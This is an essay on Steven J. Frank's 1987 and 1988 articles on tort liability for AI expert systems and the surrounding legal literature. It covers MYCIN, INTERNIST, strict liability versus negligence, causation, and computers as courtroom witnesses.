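# Steven J. Frank's 1987 article on AI tort liability and the expert-systems law writing around it

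## Expert systems and tort law before 1987

Steven J. Frank, a lawyer, published "Tort Adjudication and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Software" in the *Suffolk University Law Review* in 1987. The following year he covered the same topics more briefly in "What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two," for the engineers who read *AI Magazine*.

Both pieces concern tort law, under which an injured person can claim money for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. The software they cover is mainly expert systems, programs that apply rules or models taken from human specialists to give advice or a diagnosis in one field. Many of the examples come from medicine, where bad advice can hurt a patient who never used the software.

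### How an expert system worked

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University began building MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, in the early 1970s. It advised physicians on serious bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's builders describe a "knowledge base" that held medical knowledge, mostly as if-then rules, and a separate "inference engine" that chained the rules together. Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, put the number of rules at 500.

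One of them was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is a Bacteroides.

MYCIN mostly worked backwards through its rules, from a goal to the facts needed to reach it. Mortimer illustrates this with two toy rules. If the patient has a runny nose, a temperature and sneezing, then the patient has a cold; if the patient has a cold, then prescribe aspirin. To decide whether to prescribe aspirin, a program starts with the second rule. That rule requires a cold, so the program looks for a rule that concludes the patient has one, finds the first, and asks the user about the three symptoms. Another part of MYCIN could display the reasoning behind its advice.

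MYCIN's builders meant it to stand in for an infectious-disease specialist when none was available. As evidence of the need, they cite a 1972 study of a community hospital in which expert reviewers examined the treatment of 340 patients on antimicrobial drugs and judged only 13% of it rational. The builders planned for specialists to supply the rules, "knowledge engineers" to put them into the program, and physicians who had done neither to use the result. A lawyer would therefore have several possible defendants.

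INTERNIST, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine. For each of some 500 diseases, its builders listed the associated findings and rated how strongly each one pointed to the disease. The program converted these ratings into points, then subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease could not explain. It settled on a diagnosis when the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The ratings recorded medical judgement because the literature mostly lacked the statistics. A wrong rating is therefore hard to class as either a programming error or a mistaken medical opinion, a difficulty that also arises in the law.

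Mortimer reports a test in which INTERNIST got 25 of 43 diagnostic problems right, while the physicians who had treated the patients got 28 and clinical experts 35. Mortimer took this to mean that the program did as well as most ordinary physicians. The original study, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982), used 19 published hospital cases, chosen from 42 because the knowledge base already contained every major diagnosis in them. In eight of the 25 successes, the right disease headed a list that the program could not narrow. INTERNIST named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have, 11 against 13 for each group of doctors, but Miller and colleagues still judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

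Few such programs were in clinical use when Frank's article appeared, so lawyers were mostly writing about potential injuries. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) that few, if any, programs had active roles as consultants to physicians. Mortimer names one in daily use, PUFF, a descendant of MYCIN that diagnosed lung disease at a San Francisco hospital.

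### Negligence, strict liability and defect

Negligence is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A company that sells a drug-dosage program without testing it is negligent if ordinary testing would have caught the error that harmed a patient.

Strict product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, whether or not they were careless. If the same company tests its program thoroughly and one faulty copy still displays a fatal dose, the company is liable. The usual test came from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. The product must be in a defective condition, unreasonably dangerous to the user, and must reach the user without substantial change.

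The plaintiff has to show a defect. It may be in the design, as when a home-diagnosis program recommends an antihistamine without checking for asthma. It may be in a particular copy, as when a disk is damaged. Or the seller may have failed to give a warning, such as that the doses in a program for adults are unsafe for children. The kind of defect matters because design claims tend to resemble negligence claims, in that the plaintiff has to show that a better design was reasonably available.

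The plaintiff must also prove causation, a link between the fault and the injury. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link. If a program names the wrong infection, and a physician then examines the patient, independently reaches the same wrong conclusion and prescribes the wrong drug, a court may treat the physician's judgement as a superseding cause.

The economic loss rule bars strict product liability claims for purely financial loss, without bodily injury or damage to other property. *Software Product Liability* (Levy and Bell, 1990) describes one incident outside the rule, in which an error in a computerized radiation machine led to wrong doses that killed two people, and one within it, in which a construction company lost only money. The company blamed a spreadsheet error for a low bid on a $3 million contract and sued for $245,000.

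Financial loss could still support other claims. Chandler (1977), in *Computer Transactions*, describes a school district whose building was underinsured because a data-processing firm had made errors in an appraisal. After the building burned down, a federal court let the district sue the firm for negligence, even without a contract between them, because the firm knew the district would rely on its figures.

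### Why it mattered whether software was a product

Strict liability applied to products, while service providers were liable only for negligence. In the 1988 version, Frank attributes the difference to a seller's ability to spread a loss over many buyers by adjusting the price. So whether supplying software counted as selling a product or providing a service largely decided what an injured person would have to prove.

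Negligence was hard to prove when software failed. Chandler pointed out that a computer malfunction takes one or two billionths of a second, too fast for anyone to watch, and that few standards existed for the conduct of computer users. Plaintiffs might turn to *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that does not usually happen without it. Chandler thought its success would depend on how reliable courts believed computers to be. Mortimer doubted that it would help, since nobody could say that computers usually go wrong only through carelessness. Without the doctrine, a patient might have to find the faulty instruction and show that a careful programmer would have avoided it.

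Courts had classified software many times, though nearly always in contract disputes. The Uniform Commercial Code, the body of American sales law that supplies warranties to buyers, applies to goods, so judges had to decide whether software was a good. Levy and Bell collected the results:

| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Triangle Underwriters v. Honeywell* (1978) | Goods | The services were incidental to the sale of a system |
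| *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985) | Goods | Training, repairs and upgrades were incidental to the software package |
| *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986) | Services | The supplier designed a custom system and sold no hardware |
| *Micro-Managers v. Gregory* (1988) | Services | $55,968 of the $59,828 price paid for labor and support |

Packaged software sold with a machine generally looked like goods, and software written for one customer generally looked like a service. An expert system could be either, because its first version might be written for one hospital and later copies might be sold as packaged software.

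None of these rulings settled the tort question. Frank wrote in 1988 that no court had yet faced it, and Levy and Bell found much the same in 1990. The nearest precedents concerned printed information. In 1981 a federal appeals court found an aviation chart published by Jeppesen defective because its graphics were misleading, although every figure on it was accurate. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), another appeals court treated charts as products because the publisher mass-produced them and pilots were likely to rely on them unaltered. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) extended strict liability to a publisher whose faulty information had come from the government. But in *Cardozo v. True* (1977), a Florida court refused to call the information in a cookbook a product after a woman fell ill from eating an exotic ingredient in one of its recipes. A packaged diagnostic program seems closer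 to a chart than to a cookbook, since people consult it for a technical answer to act on. But a physician was supposed to question the program's answer, which weakened the comparison to charts.

### The failure of "computer malpractice"

If a program counted as a service, a plaintiff could try to hold its programmers to a professional standard, as patients do with doctors, but such attempts mostly failed. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), an NCR salesman had studied Chatlos's business and advised it to buy NCR equipment, but the system never performed several of the promised functions. The federal trial court in New Jersey held NCR liable for breach of contract. In a footnote, it rejected the further claim of computer malpractice, saying that without sound precedent it "declines the invitation to create a new tort." The judge reasoned that technical complexity and importance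 to business did not justify a higher level of responsibility.

Other courts quoted the footnote widely. Kaner, in *Computer Malpractice*, attributes the courts' resistance to what judges expected of a profession: long training, a code of ethics, discipline for those who break it, a duty to put society ahead of private gain, and a license. Programming had few or none of these. Courts that rejected computer malpractice could still hear ordinary negligence claims. In *Invacare v. Sperry* (1984), the court agreed that computer malpractice did not exist, but let the customer argue that no reasonable person would have recommended the system. The clear exception to the rejection of a professional standard was *Data Processing Services*, in which the Indiana court classed the software as a service and also held the programmers to the skill of well-informed members of their trade.

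Another route to professional responsibility bears more directly on expert systems. The Internal Revenue Service ruled in 1985 that someone who writes a program that goes beyond mechanical help with a tax return may count as a tax return preparer, and so face penalties. The ruling did not create malpractice liability, but Kaner saw the same principle in malpractice law, where a person who gives bad medical care can be sued for it without being a doctor. Kaner thought that a company whose program offered medical advice could probably be sued the same way.

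### Who had written before Frank

By 1987 lawyers had been discussing these problems for more than a decade. A 1981 journal foreword, *Removing Some Impediments to Development of America's Third- and Fourth-Generation Health Care*, mentions a 1974 national conference in Boston on the legal aspects of automated health care. Chandler's survey followed in 1977. A 1980 comment in the *Oklahoma Law Review*, which Mortimer summarizes, compared software to a suit that can be tailored, bought off the rack, or bought off the rack and altered. Michael Gemignani's general article on software and product liability appeared in 1981.

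The fullest early treatment of medical programs came the same year. Brannigan and Dayhoff (1981), in *Liability for Personal Injuries Caused by Defective Medical Computer Programs*, predicted that courts would treat such programs as products and hold their manufacturers strictly liable. They warned hospitals too, since a hospital that writes its own program may count as its manufacturer. Mortimer draws on them for four tests that separate products from services:

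- Tangibility: a product has value in its physical form, while a disk is worth little apart from the ideas on it.
- Ownership: a person can possess a product.
- Correction of defects: a product can be repaired after delivery, and programmers can debug a program, whereas a service is over once performed.
- Distribution: identical copies sold to many buyers look like products.

The tests give mixed results. Debugging and mass sale favor treating software as a "product", but its tangibility is doubtful. Brannigan and Dayhoff also thought the idea of a defect was hard to apply to software, because design merges into production and it may be nearly impossible to tell whether a feature was deliberate or a mistake. They compared a medical program to a navigational chart. The physician may trust the data but must still exercise judgement, for instance when a patient has an unusual susceptibility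 that would not trigger an alert.

Gill discussed expert systems explicitly in a 1986 comment in the *High Technology Law Journal*, "Medical Expert Systems: Grappling With Issues of Liability". In the passages Mortimer quotes, Gill is less sure that they are products. Gill wrote that one of the more persuasive arguments for calling them services is that they "practice medicine". The patient neither owns nor operates the program, and when a physician uses it, the product is inseparable from the service. Home programs are different because the injured person would also be the user.

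Gill's point is strong in a suit against the physician but weaker in one against the maker. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), where a needle broke in a dental patient's jaw, the New Jersey court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable and concluded that liability belonged with the manufacturer. The needle was still a product even though the dentist used it to provide a service. But Gill had found something the older cases did not cover, because an expert system, unlike a needle, produces an opinion.

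Other writers had addressed related questions. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, suggested that courts might one day require physicians to consult diagnostic computers, so that a doctor could be at fault for ignoring one. Nycum, Fong, Snow and Bartlett published "Artificial Intelligence and Certain Resulting Legal Issues" in *The Computer Lawyer* in 1985. A 1986 article by Willick, cited by Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) in *Computers in medicine*, dealt with malpractice and the unauthorized practice of professions when computers serve as decision aids.

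Lucash (1986) wrote about the subject for a technical readership before Frank did. *Legal liability for malfunction and misuse of expert systems* appeared in the *SIGCHI Bulletin*, a periodical for specialists in how people use computers, two years before the *AI Magazine* version of Frank's article.

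## What Frank argued in 1987 and 1988

The *AI Magazine* version is the second half of a two-part article. The first half, *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part One* (1988), covers ways for developers to protect their work. In it, Frank also wrote that technology was taking more and more cognitive tasks out of human control, and that this would change the assumptions behind existing legal rules. The second half applies that idea to accidents and trials. It refers readers to the 1987 law review article for "comprehensive attention" to the law on both subjects, so the two articles probably share their main conclusions. This section describes the arguments in the 1988 version, which is six pages long and cites no tort cases. The 1987 article may have qualified them.

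Frank told engineers that the size of any one award mattered less than whether the law allowed awards in that type of case at all. Awards for identical injuries vary enormously, so a company can rarely forecast them. But it can estimate its overall exposure from precedent, and that estimate affects how much it spends on debugging, safety analysis and quality control.

### Two policy choices

Frank argued that every liability question depends on the standard of care expected of the defendant and the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Someone has already suffered a loss, and the law can only decide who bears it.

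Courts adjust the ordinary standard of reasonable care to the circumstances. They have held innkeepers liable for the "slightest negligence" because guests place so much trust in them. When an activity is so dangerous or unfamiliar that no amount of care can prevent accidents, courts impose liability regardless of fault, as a cost of doing business.

Frank argued that causation is a policy choice too. An engineer could trace a patient's injury back to a faulty rule, then to the specialist who supplied it, and then to whoever trained the specialist. Courts have to stop somewhere, and they decide where based on what they think is fair to defendants. Liberal tests allow liability for results linked by an unbroken chain of events, excluding only extremely unpredictable ones. Restrictive tests limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen, which leaves more of the loss with plaintiffs.

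If Frank was right, a court may hold only the doctor liable because it wants doctors to answer for medical decisions. A later court with other priorities may also hold the software company liable.

### How a service becomes a product

Frank thought that whether a supplier is selling a product or a service should depend on how closely it works with the customer, and he reported that most commentators agreed. The more technical help and support a supplier provides, the more the deal looks like a service.

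Frank argued that an expert system could begin as a service and become a product. He classified the first contract as a service because developers have to immerse themselves in a field before they can write a program for it. If the finished program suited a whole class of users, later sales might look like sales of a product.

A patient injured at the tenth hospital would then have an easier claim than one injured at the first, although the program has probably improved in the meantime. Loss-spreading explains the difference, since a developer with ten customers can raise its price slightly for all of them, which a developer with one customer can't do. The difference is harder to explain to the patients, who took no part in either deal. The support a hospital receives also has little to do with how a wrong answer hurts someone. Frank accepted that the results would be ambiguous. Courts look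 at how the supplier provides software because the nature of software is uncertain.

### The licensing argument

Strict liability still requires a causal link, which Frank expected to be strongest for mass-marketed programs. A consumer who buys a program and gets no other help has to rely on it entirely, so any harm can be traced directly to the program.

Frank doubted that AI programs would reach consumers this way any time soon. They were enormously expensive to produce, and human experts would be reluctant to give up control of their expertise. Licensed professions in particular had shown they could defend themselves against unauthorized practice. Mortimer describes the same obstacle in medicine, quoting Brannigan and Dayhoff on doctors' "effective monopoly" over medical decisions. Mortimer adds that strict liability might reinforce this monopoly by deterring companies from making programs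 for home use.

For the foreseeable future, then, Frank expected most such programs to serve as aids to human experts. This would cost developers the consumer market but spare them a great deal of liability. The argument has three steps:

1. The law treats something as a cause of an injury only if it contributed materially to the injury.
2. Restrictions on unauthorized practice prohibit a program from contributing materially to a professional decision.
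3. The responsibility for a bad decision therefore lies with the professional.

Frank illustrated this with a doctor who blames a diagnostic program for improper treatment. The doctor would be admitting to letting a computer practice medicine. Frank wrote that a profession that reserves its work for its own members in return accepts complete responsibility for their misjudgments.

### A doctor misled by a program

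Frank gave few details about this hypothetical doctor. Suppose a hospital doctor consults a packaged program about a patient with a fever. The program names the wrong infection, the doctor prescribes a drug that doesn't work, and the patient suffers permanent harm.

The patient sues the doctor for malpractice. The doctor cannot avoid liability by blaming the program, for the reason Frank gave. If following the program's advice was careless, the patient wins an award of, say, $300,000.

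The doctor now sues the developer to recover the money. Frank wrote that the doctor must first show that the program contained a defect, whether the claim is for strict liability or negligence. A wrong diagnosis may not be enough, because the law requires only that a human doctor's diagnosis be reasonable, and reasonable diagnoses are sometimes wrong. If the patient had a rare disease that looks like a common one, a program that names the common one has made the same mistake many careful doctors would make. If a programmer typed a threshold incorrectly, the program is plainly defective. Most cases would probably fall between these, such as when a specialist supplied a rule that other specialists would dispute. Frank thought separating programming errors from legitimate mistakes of judgement would "prove formidable," and the 1988 version does not propose a test.

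One possible test is to compare a program's record with that of doctors on the same cases, as the INTERNIST study had done. This shows whether the program is good enough to use, but not whether a defect caused a particular wrong answer.

The economic loss rule is a more practical obstacle. The patient suffered a physical injury, but the doctor's $300,000 loss is purely financial. Frank concluded that the doctor probably could not rely on strict liability, even if the program was a product. The doctor would have to prove negligence, which would be difficult if the developer had taken reasonable care in debugging the program and had warned of its limitations.

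The 1988 version does not mention one way around this. Under section 886B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a user who had failed to discover a product's defect could seek indemnity, or repayment of damages, from the supplier if the defect made them both liable to a third person. The doctor would then pass on the patient's claim for physical injury instead of suing over a separate financial loss. But this works only if the developer was also liable to the patient, and under the licensing argument, it was not.

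Frank argued that how much debugging and warning was reasonable depended on how reliable a program was and how it worked. A "shallow" system links findings directly to conclusions, as MYCIN's rule about Bacteroides does. A "deep" system derives its conclusions from a model of causes, for example of how the kidneys regulate salt and water. Frank expected deep systems to give acceptable results over the whole useful range of the model. A shallow system has no such model to use when a case does not fit its rules. He therefore thought courts would expect greater vigilance from developers of shallow systems, and also from developers of deep systems whose models were not robust.

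This would have given developers something definite to put in a warning. Mortimer points out that warning about software is harder than warning about a drug's side effects, because nobody can list undiscovered bugs. A developer can, however, state which diseases and which kinds of patients a program covers. But judging whether a causal model is robust takes expertise in both medicine and computing, so a trial over robustness would probably become a contest between expert witnesses.

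### Does licensing protect the developer?

Frank's licensing argument is the main protection for developers in the 1988 version, but it has a gap. Its second step relies on licensing laws, which determine who may practice medicine, but its conclusion depends on what caused an injury. A program with no legal right to decide a patient's treatment may still determine it in practice if a busy doctor accepts whatever it displays.

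Frank could have replied that legal causation is a matter of policy, so courts may hold the profession responsible to keep doctors in charge. But policy also gives reasons to hold the developer liable, since it can test the program and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, which is Frank's own explanation for strict product liability.

The point about the doctor's admission explains only why a doctor cannot use the program as an excuse. The patient has admitted nothing and can sue the developer directly. Because that claim is for physical injury, the economic loss rule does not block strict liability either. In *Expert System Liability*, a message to an online AI discussion list, Cole (1987) predicted that an injured person's lawyer would sue everybody involved because the law was unclear about who was liable.

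The two tests of causation that Frank described don't help the developer much either. If the doctor followed the program's advice, the chain from the faulty rule to the injury is unbroken, which satisfies the liberal test. The restrictive test depends on what the developer could foresee, and a company that sells medical advice to doctors can foresee that some of them will follow it. Section 449 of the Restatement supported the same conclusion. Under it, a third person's act does not relieve a negligent defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Releasing an untested diagnostic program is negligent largely because doctors are likely to rely on it.

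Mortimer took a more qualified view than Frank when discussing COMET, a program of just over a hundred rules that advised doctors on whether a patient had validly consented to treatment. The British Medical Association published it and sold it by mail on diskette. The opening screen displayed a notice that users were responsible for their own decisions. Mortimer thought that the doctor's judgement "arguably breaks the chain of causation" needed for strict liability, but that if medical staff came to rely on COMET as a standard tool, its maker might be in the same position as the maker of a defective scalpel.

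The comparison makes protection depend on how doctors use a program in practice. Mortimer notes that medical staff already relied on CAT scans, which a computer assembles, without questioning their accuracy. If courts also faulted doctors for ignoring diagnostic programs, as Averill had suggested they might, they would be pressing doctors to use the programs while treating that use as a free and independent choice. A doctor using MYCIN in place of an absent specialist would often have known less about the infection than was written into the program's rules.

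The argument is sound for a doctor who examines the patient and forms a separate opinion. If the doctor would have prescribed the same drug anyway, the program made no difference. For cases between that doctor and one who merely copies the program's answer, courts can divide the damages according to fault, an option Frank's all-or-nothing treatment leaves out. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a later law review article, describes this as the likely result, with a human's intervening act reducing a developer's liability without removing it.

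Drug companies had a more limited protection of this kind. A company usually met its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The rule did not excuse a badly made drug and, by analogy, would not excuse a badly made program.

### Factories and design offices

Many AI programs had nothing to do with licensed professions, and for these Frank again looked at whether a person stood between the program and the injury. In a consulting service, somebody's judgement would usually come in between, so there would probably be a gap in the causal chain unless the program communicated directly with the injured customer. Sales are more impersonal, so a fault in a product can reach the buyer without anyone exercising judgement.

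Frank therefore expected developers of computer-aided manufacturing software to face increasing liability. For example, if a program controls the welding of a bicycle frame and sets the temperature too low, the weak frame may go straight to a shop and break under its first rider. Frank thought any assistance "not filtered through independent human oversight" could connect the software to an injury from a manufacturing defect, and there would be more such connections as software controlled more of the factory.

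Design software seemed safer to Frank because he expected engineers to keep making the basic and creative decisions in product design, alongside computers, long after manufacturing had become largely automatic. If a design program proposes tubing that is too thin, an engineer may notice, and the engineer's approval may break the chain of causation.

The difference is plausible as a matter of degree, but it has the same weakness as the licensing argument. An engineer who cannot repeat a program's stress calculation by hand is approving it on trust, much as the doctor does. A design error can also do more damage than a welding error, because it affects every frame the company makes. Frank's distinction is about how easily a plaintiff could connect software to an injury, and is of little use for judging how many people each kind of software might hurt.

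### The forecast

Frank drew a general prediction from these cases that "increased trustworthiness inevitably results in heightened liability." As people trust a program more, they check it less, so there are fewer human decisions to break the chain of causation between the program and an injury. A program that improves from passive assistant to independent practitioner may cause fewer accidents, but the people behind it will be liable for a larger share of them.

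Frank was not consistent about who those people would be. He referred to developers in the passage on manufacturing, but to the computers' "owners" in the general forecast. In the medical example these would often be different parties, since the hospital might own a system that a software company wrote. The difference matters considerably to an engineer deciding whether to enter the business.

Frank also predicted that once devices could exercise judgement, courts would examine their behaviour directly. After an accident with an ordinary product, courts ask whether the manufacturer designed or made it badly, whether the seller supplied it in a defective condition and whether the buyer misused it. The product matters only as evidence about those people. Frank expected the standards for humans and machines to begin to merge as their tasks became similar.

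If a court judged a diagnostic program as it judges a doctor, the developer would regain some of the protection lost on causation. A reasonable mistake would not count as a defect, so the developer would escape liability for some wrong answers. The 1988 version does not explain how a human standard of reasonableness would fit with strict product liability, which does not depend on fault.

Whatever the liability standard, Frank expected a human being or "a corporation possessing a bank account" to pay damages. In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992), Wein went further and argued that some machines should be liable themselves.

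### Computers as witnesses

In the rest of the 1988 version, Frank asks whether a computer could testify as an expert. He thought it would have some appeal for lawyers because it would answer quickly, hold more knowledge than a person and not be unsettled by hostile questioning.

A witness must promise to tell the truth, under penalty of perjury. Frank thought that no existing machine could do this, because none was capable of anything like a voluntary moral choice. A programmer, a user or the party calling the computer would have to take responsibility for its answers.

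The rule against hearsay was a bigger obstacle. It generally excludes statements offered as true when their source is not in court to face questions. Frank traced it to the 1603 treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, who was convicted largely on a statement by an alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham. Raleigh said that Cobham had withdrawn the statement, but the prosecutor refused to produce Cobham. Frank reasoned that a computer's output must be hearsay unless the computer can answer questions itself. The rule had exceptions, notably for routine business records. It also did not bar output used only to prove that somebody had used a computer.

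Frank stated the hearsay rule too broadly. The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, limit hearsay to statements made by a person, so a reading that a machine produces without human input arguably isn't hearsay. The hearsay objection fits expert systems better, because their rules record what absent specialists told the builders.

To testify, a computer would have to understand questions and give answers that a jury could follow. Recognizing speech was the least important part, since courts already accepted written questions and answers for deaf and mute witnesses. Working out what a question meant was much harder. Frank suggested that the predictable routines of a trial might help by reducing the general knowledge a program needed.

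Cross-examination would be harder still. Lawyers probe an expert's qualifications, assumptions, reasoning and possible bias. A program would have to trace its conclusions back to their sources, and recalculate at conversational speed when a lawyer changed an assumption. Bias would be especially difficult to expose. A program's rules reflect the preferences of the specialists who supplied them, and its builders may add others, for instance when they decide which rule prevails if several apply. A program with fixed rules doesn't contain the reasons for them. Its builders could add those reasons, or human experts could stand by to explain them, but Frank thought either would make the computer "a most ungainly witness." Only a system that gathered and evaluated its own knowledge could defend its opinions properly, and that was a distant goal.

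Frank nevertheless expected computers to testify eventually. He thought that as people came to regard computers as authorities, judges would tolerate imperfect communication to hear the machines' testimony.

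## Cole, Gemignani and other writers up to 1993

George S. Cole, a lawyer in Menlo Park, California, was working on the same subject at about the same time as Frank. In the 10 December 1987 message to the AI discussion list, Cole mentioned having researched the area and said a paper was waiting for the editors of the *Computer/Law Journal*. The journal published the paper, which runs to just over a hundred pages, in spring 1990 as *Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*.

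### Advice that loses money

Cole's message discussed an investor named Joe, who used an expert system and lost money in the stock market crash of October 1987. Joe had no physical injury, so the economic loss rule was an obstacle to a strict product liability claim. Cole turned instead to negligent misrepresentation under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, people who supply false information in the course of business, to guide others in their business transactions, are liable for the money those others lose by justifiably relying on it. The plaintiff must prove that the supplier failed to use reasonable care or competence in obtaining or communicating the information.

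Cole contrasted two cases. In *Black, Jackson and Simmons Insurance Brokerage v. IBM* (1982), an Illinois court rejected a claim under section 552 because IBM had sold the firm hardware and software for processing information. On the court's strict reading, supplying the information itself was not IBM's business. *Independent School District No. 454 v. Statistical Tabulating Corporation* (1973) was the case of the underinsured school that Chandler had described. There the defendant had done the calculations and delivered the figures, and the court allowed a negligence claim. It suggested six factors to consider:

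- whether anyone had guaranteed that the information was correct
- whether the defendant knew the plaintiff would rely on it
- whether liability would extend only to a small group
- whether there was proof that the plaintiff received a correction once the error came to light
- whether an innocent party would otherwise bear the cost of another's professional mistakes
- whether liability would encourage precautions

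An expert system falls between the two cases because the customer runs it, as IBM's customer did, but the seller has supplied much of the knowledge behind the answer. Zoppini (1989), in *Les systèmes-experts et la responsabilité civile*, surveyed the American writing for a French journal and described two other ways of selling the technology. A company could sell a "shell", an inference engine with no knowledge in it, which is close to what IBM sold. Or it could keep the system and sell its answers, much as Statistical Tabulating had sold its figures.

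The small-group factor helps sellers of packaged software, because a company with 10,000 customers doesn't know who will rely on its program the way a developer writing for one bank does. Mass sale strengthened the case for strict liability when a program caused physical injury, but it weakened a claim for careless financial advice. Frank's misled doctor, whose loss was purely financial, might also have tried a claim under section 552, but would still have had to prove carelessness.

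Cole also asked whether Joe's program had made a mistake at all. If Joe had said the money was to stay invested for 15 years, the crash might have been a temporary setback, and Joe would have caused the loss by selling at the bottom. On this approach, a court would judge the advice against the user's stated goals, and a bad result alone would not prove a mistake.

Cole thought that licensed professionals who supplied a program's knowledge could be liable for its mistakes, and that the company probably could not fully shield them. Other specialists might have to ask the company to cover their losses, depending on their contracts. Frank thought licensing placed responsibility on the professional who used a program, but Cole thought it could also expose a professional who had helped to build one.

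Some mistakes would come from gaps in communication between the specialists and the knowledge engineers. A program for investors might need rules about market psychology, for example. The specialists might not mention them because they thought the computer would only do arithmetic, and the engineers might not know enough about markets to ask. Cole urged companies to "plan defensively" while the law was still unsettled. Doing so would reduce immediate profits but could save the industry far more later. Cole also hoped that careful companies would influence the rules that courts adopted.

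### What Cole concluded in 1990

According to Kingston's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), Cole's 1990 view was that product law was "partially applicable at best" to AI systems. Cole preferred to treat them as services, while acknowledging that the law was ill-defined. If they were services, injured people would usually have to prove negligence, so their claims would depend on what a careful developer had to do.

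Cole began with the duty to take reasonable care over information, again relying on the school district's case. Cole thought developers probably also had a duty to provide checks for bad input, as long as the checks were inexpensive, simple and harmless. Suppose a nurse enters a patient's weight as 150, in pounds, and the program reads it as kilograms. A dose based on weight will be more than twice what it should be. A message asking the nurse to confirm any unusually high weight could catch the error and would cost almost nothing to add.

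Cole suggested applying the law on ultrahazardous activities to programs in which an input mistake could directly threaten life, such as one that administers medicine. These programs would then carry liability without fault even if they were services, so it would matter much less whether a program was a product or a service.

But the doctrine is a poor fit for a dosing program. Courts had applied it mainly to activities like blasting, and one Restatement factor was whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. Testing and input checks can eliminate much of a dosing program's risk, and Cole expected developers of ordinary programs to provide such checks.

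Cole also thought developers had to tell buyers about a system's limitations. This is straightforward for known flaws but not for undiscovered ones. Gemignani had raised the same problem in 1981. Mortimer's comparison with drug side effects came from Gemignani, who wrote that warnings about computer problems had to remain "somewhat vague and uncertain."

### Gemignani's case for spreading the risk

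Michael Gemignani's "Product Liability and Software" (1981) was about software in general. Mortimer cites it to show that negligence is hard to prove, because a plaintiff might need an expert witness to identify the exact location and cause of a defect.

In a passage Mortimer quotes, Gemignani argued that when society has to use a technology that nobody fully understands or controls, all its users should share the risks evenly. Strict liability can do this through prices. If a program has 1,000 customers and causes one $300,000 injury a year, the developer can cover the award by charging each customer $300 more a year.

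Frank explained strict liability by the same mechanism, but Gemignani's reason for it applies more widely. A program written for one hospital may be as hard to understand as a packaged one, so the argument from ignorance applies to both, although a developer with one customer has nobody else to share the cost.

Gemignani also recognized that the burden might be intolerable for manufacturers, who might insist on disclaiming all liability. An effective disclaimer would leave the loss with the injured person and defeat the purpose of spreading it. But a disclaimer probably would not have worked against a strict liability claim, because the official comments to section 402A stated that a disclaimer between buyer and seller did not affect a consumer's claim. A specific warning was more useful because it could make a product safe enough to use.

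Gemignani returned to these subjects in "Laying Down the Law to Robots" (1984), "Potential Liability for Use of Expert Systems" and "Some Legal Aspects of Expert Systems" (1991). Zoppini quotes Gemignani, without naming the article, on tasks, such as flying aircraft, that require faster and more accurate responses than a person can manage. Gemignani wrote that for such tasks "it may be unreasonable not to rely upon an expert-system." By this reasoning, an airline could be negligent for leaving a decision to its pilots.

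Zoppini extended the point to other professions using the "locality rule", under which courts compared a country doctor with other country doctors. The rule made sense when only city doctors had good libraries and specialist colleagues nearby. American courts were already abandoning it, and expert systems could bring specialist knowledge to doctors anywhere.

That argument holds only if the programs are better than unaided professionals, and there was little evidence of this in medicine. Zoppini listed MYCIN among the systems in daily use, but it never entered routine clinical practice. Gemignani's claim was narrower and easier to defend, because it concerned tasks that people were physically too slow to do.

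### Mortimer's division by type of defect

Mortimer wanted strict liability for manufacturing defects in mass-produced programs, including those that doctors used. Negligence would govern design errors, programs written for one hospital and the doctors' own conduct.

Much then depends on what counts as a manufacturing defect. Zoppini gave the usual definition, a flaw in a particular item, but Mortimer drew the line between designing a program and encoding it. Suppose a specialist decides that a laboratory value above 5 calls for urgent treatment, someone types 50 instead, and the company ships 500 identical copies. On Zoppini's definition this is a design defect, because every copy has it. Mortimer would call it a manufacturing defect and hold the company strictly liable, because the person typing failed to carry out the design. If the specialist had chosen the wrong value, the patient would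 have to prove negligence.

This partly answers a question Frank left open, how to separate programming errors from mistakes of judgement. But patients would need the developer's records to find out who made the mistake, and Mortimer accepted Brannigan and Dayhoff's point that design and production are hard to tell apart in software.

The division also gives patients less protection against specialists' errors, which may be the more serious danger. Zoppini observed that a specialist's outdated knowledge normally harms only that specialist's own patients, but in an expert system it can harm many people the specialist has never met. Zoppini thought the producer could be liable for such errors even if the specialist was not an employee, because those who profit from other people's work should also bear its risks. Since every copy could repeat the same error, Zoppini also proposed that consumer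 or professional associations in Italy seek court orders against defective systems before more people were hurt.

Mortimer and Zoppini also differed on whether a patient can sue the manufacturer when a doctor has used the program. Mortimer thought so, because these programs are meant to benefit patients. Zoppini reported that American writers generally rejected strict liability here, since the program reached the patient only through the doctor's judgement. In support, Zoppini cited *Barbee v. Rogers* (1968), in which a Texas court refused to apply strict liability to optometrists who had supplied contact lenses. But Mortimer pointed out that the plaintiff had not proved any flaw in the lenses and had complained about how the optometrists fitted them, so the case has little bearing on the maker of a faulty program.

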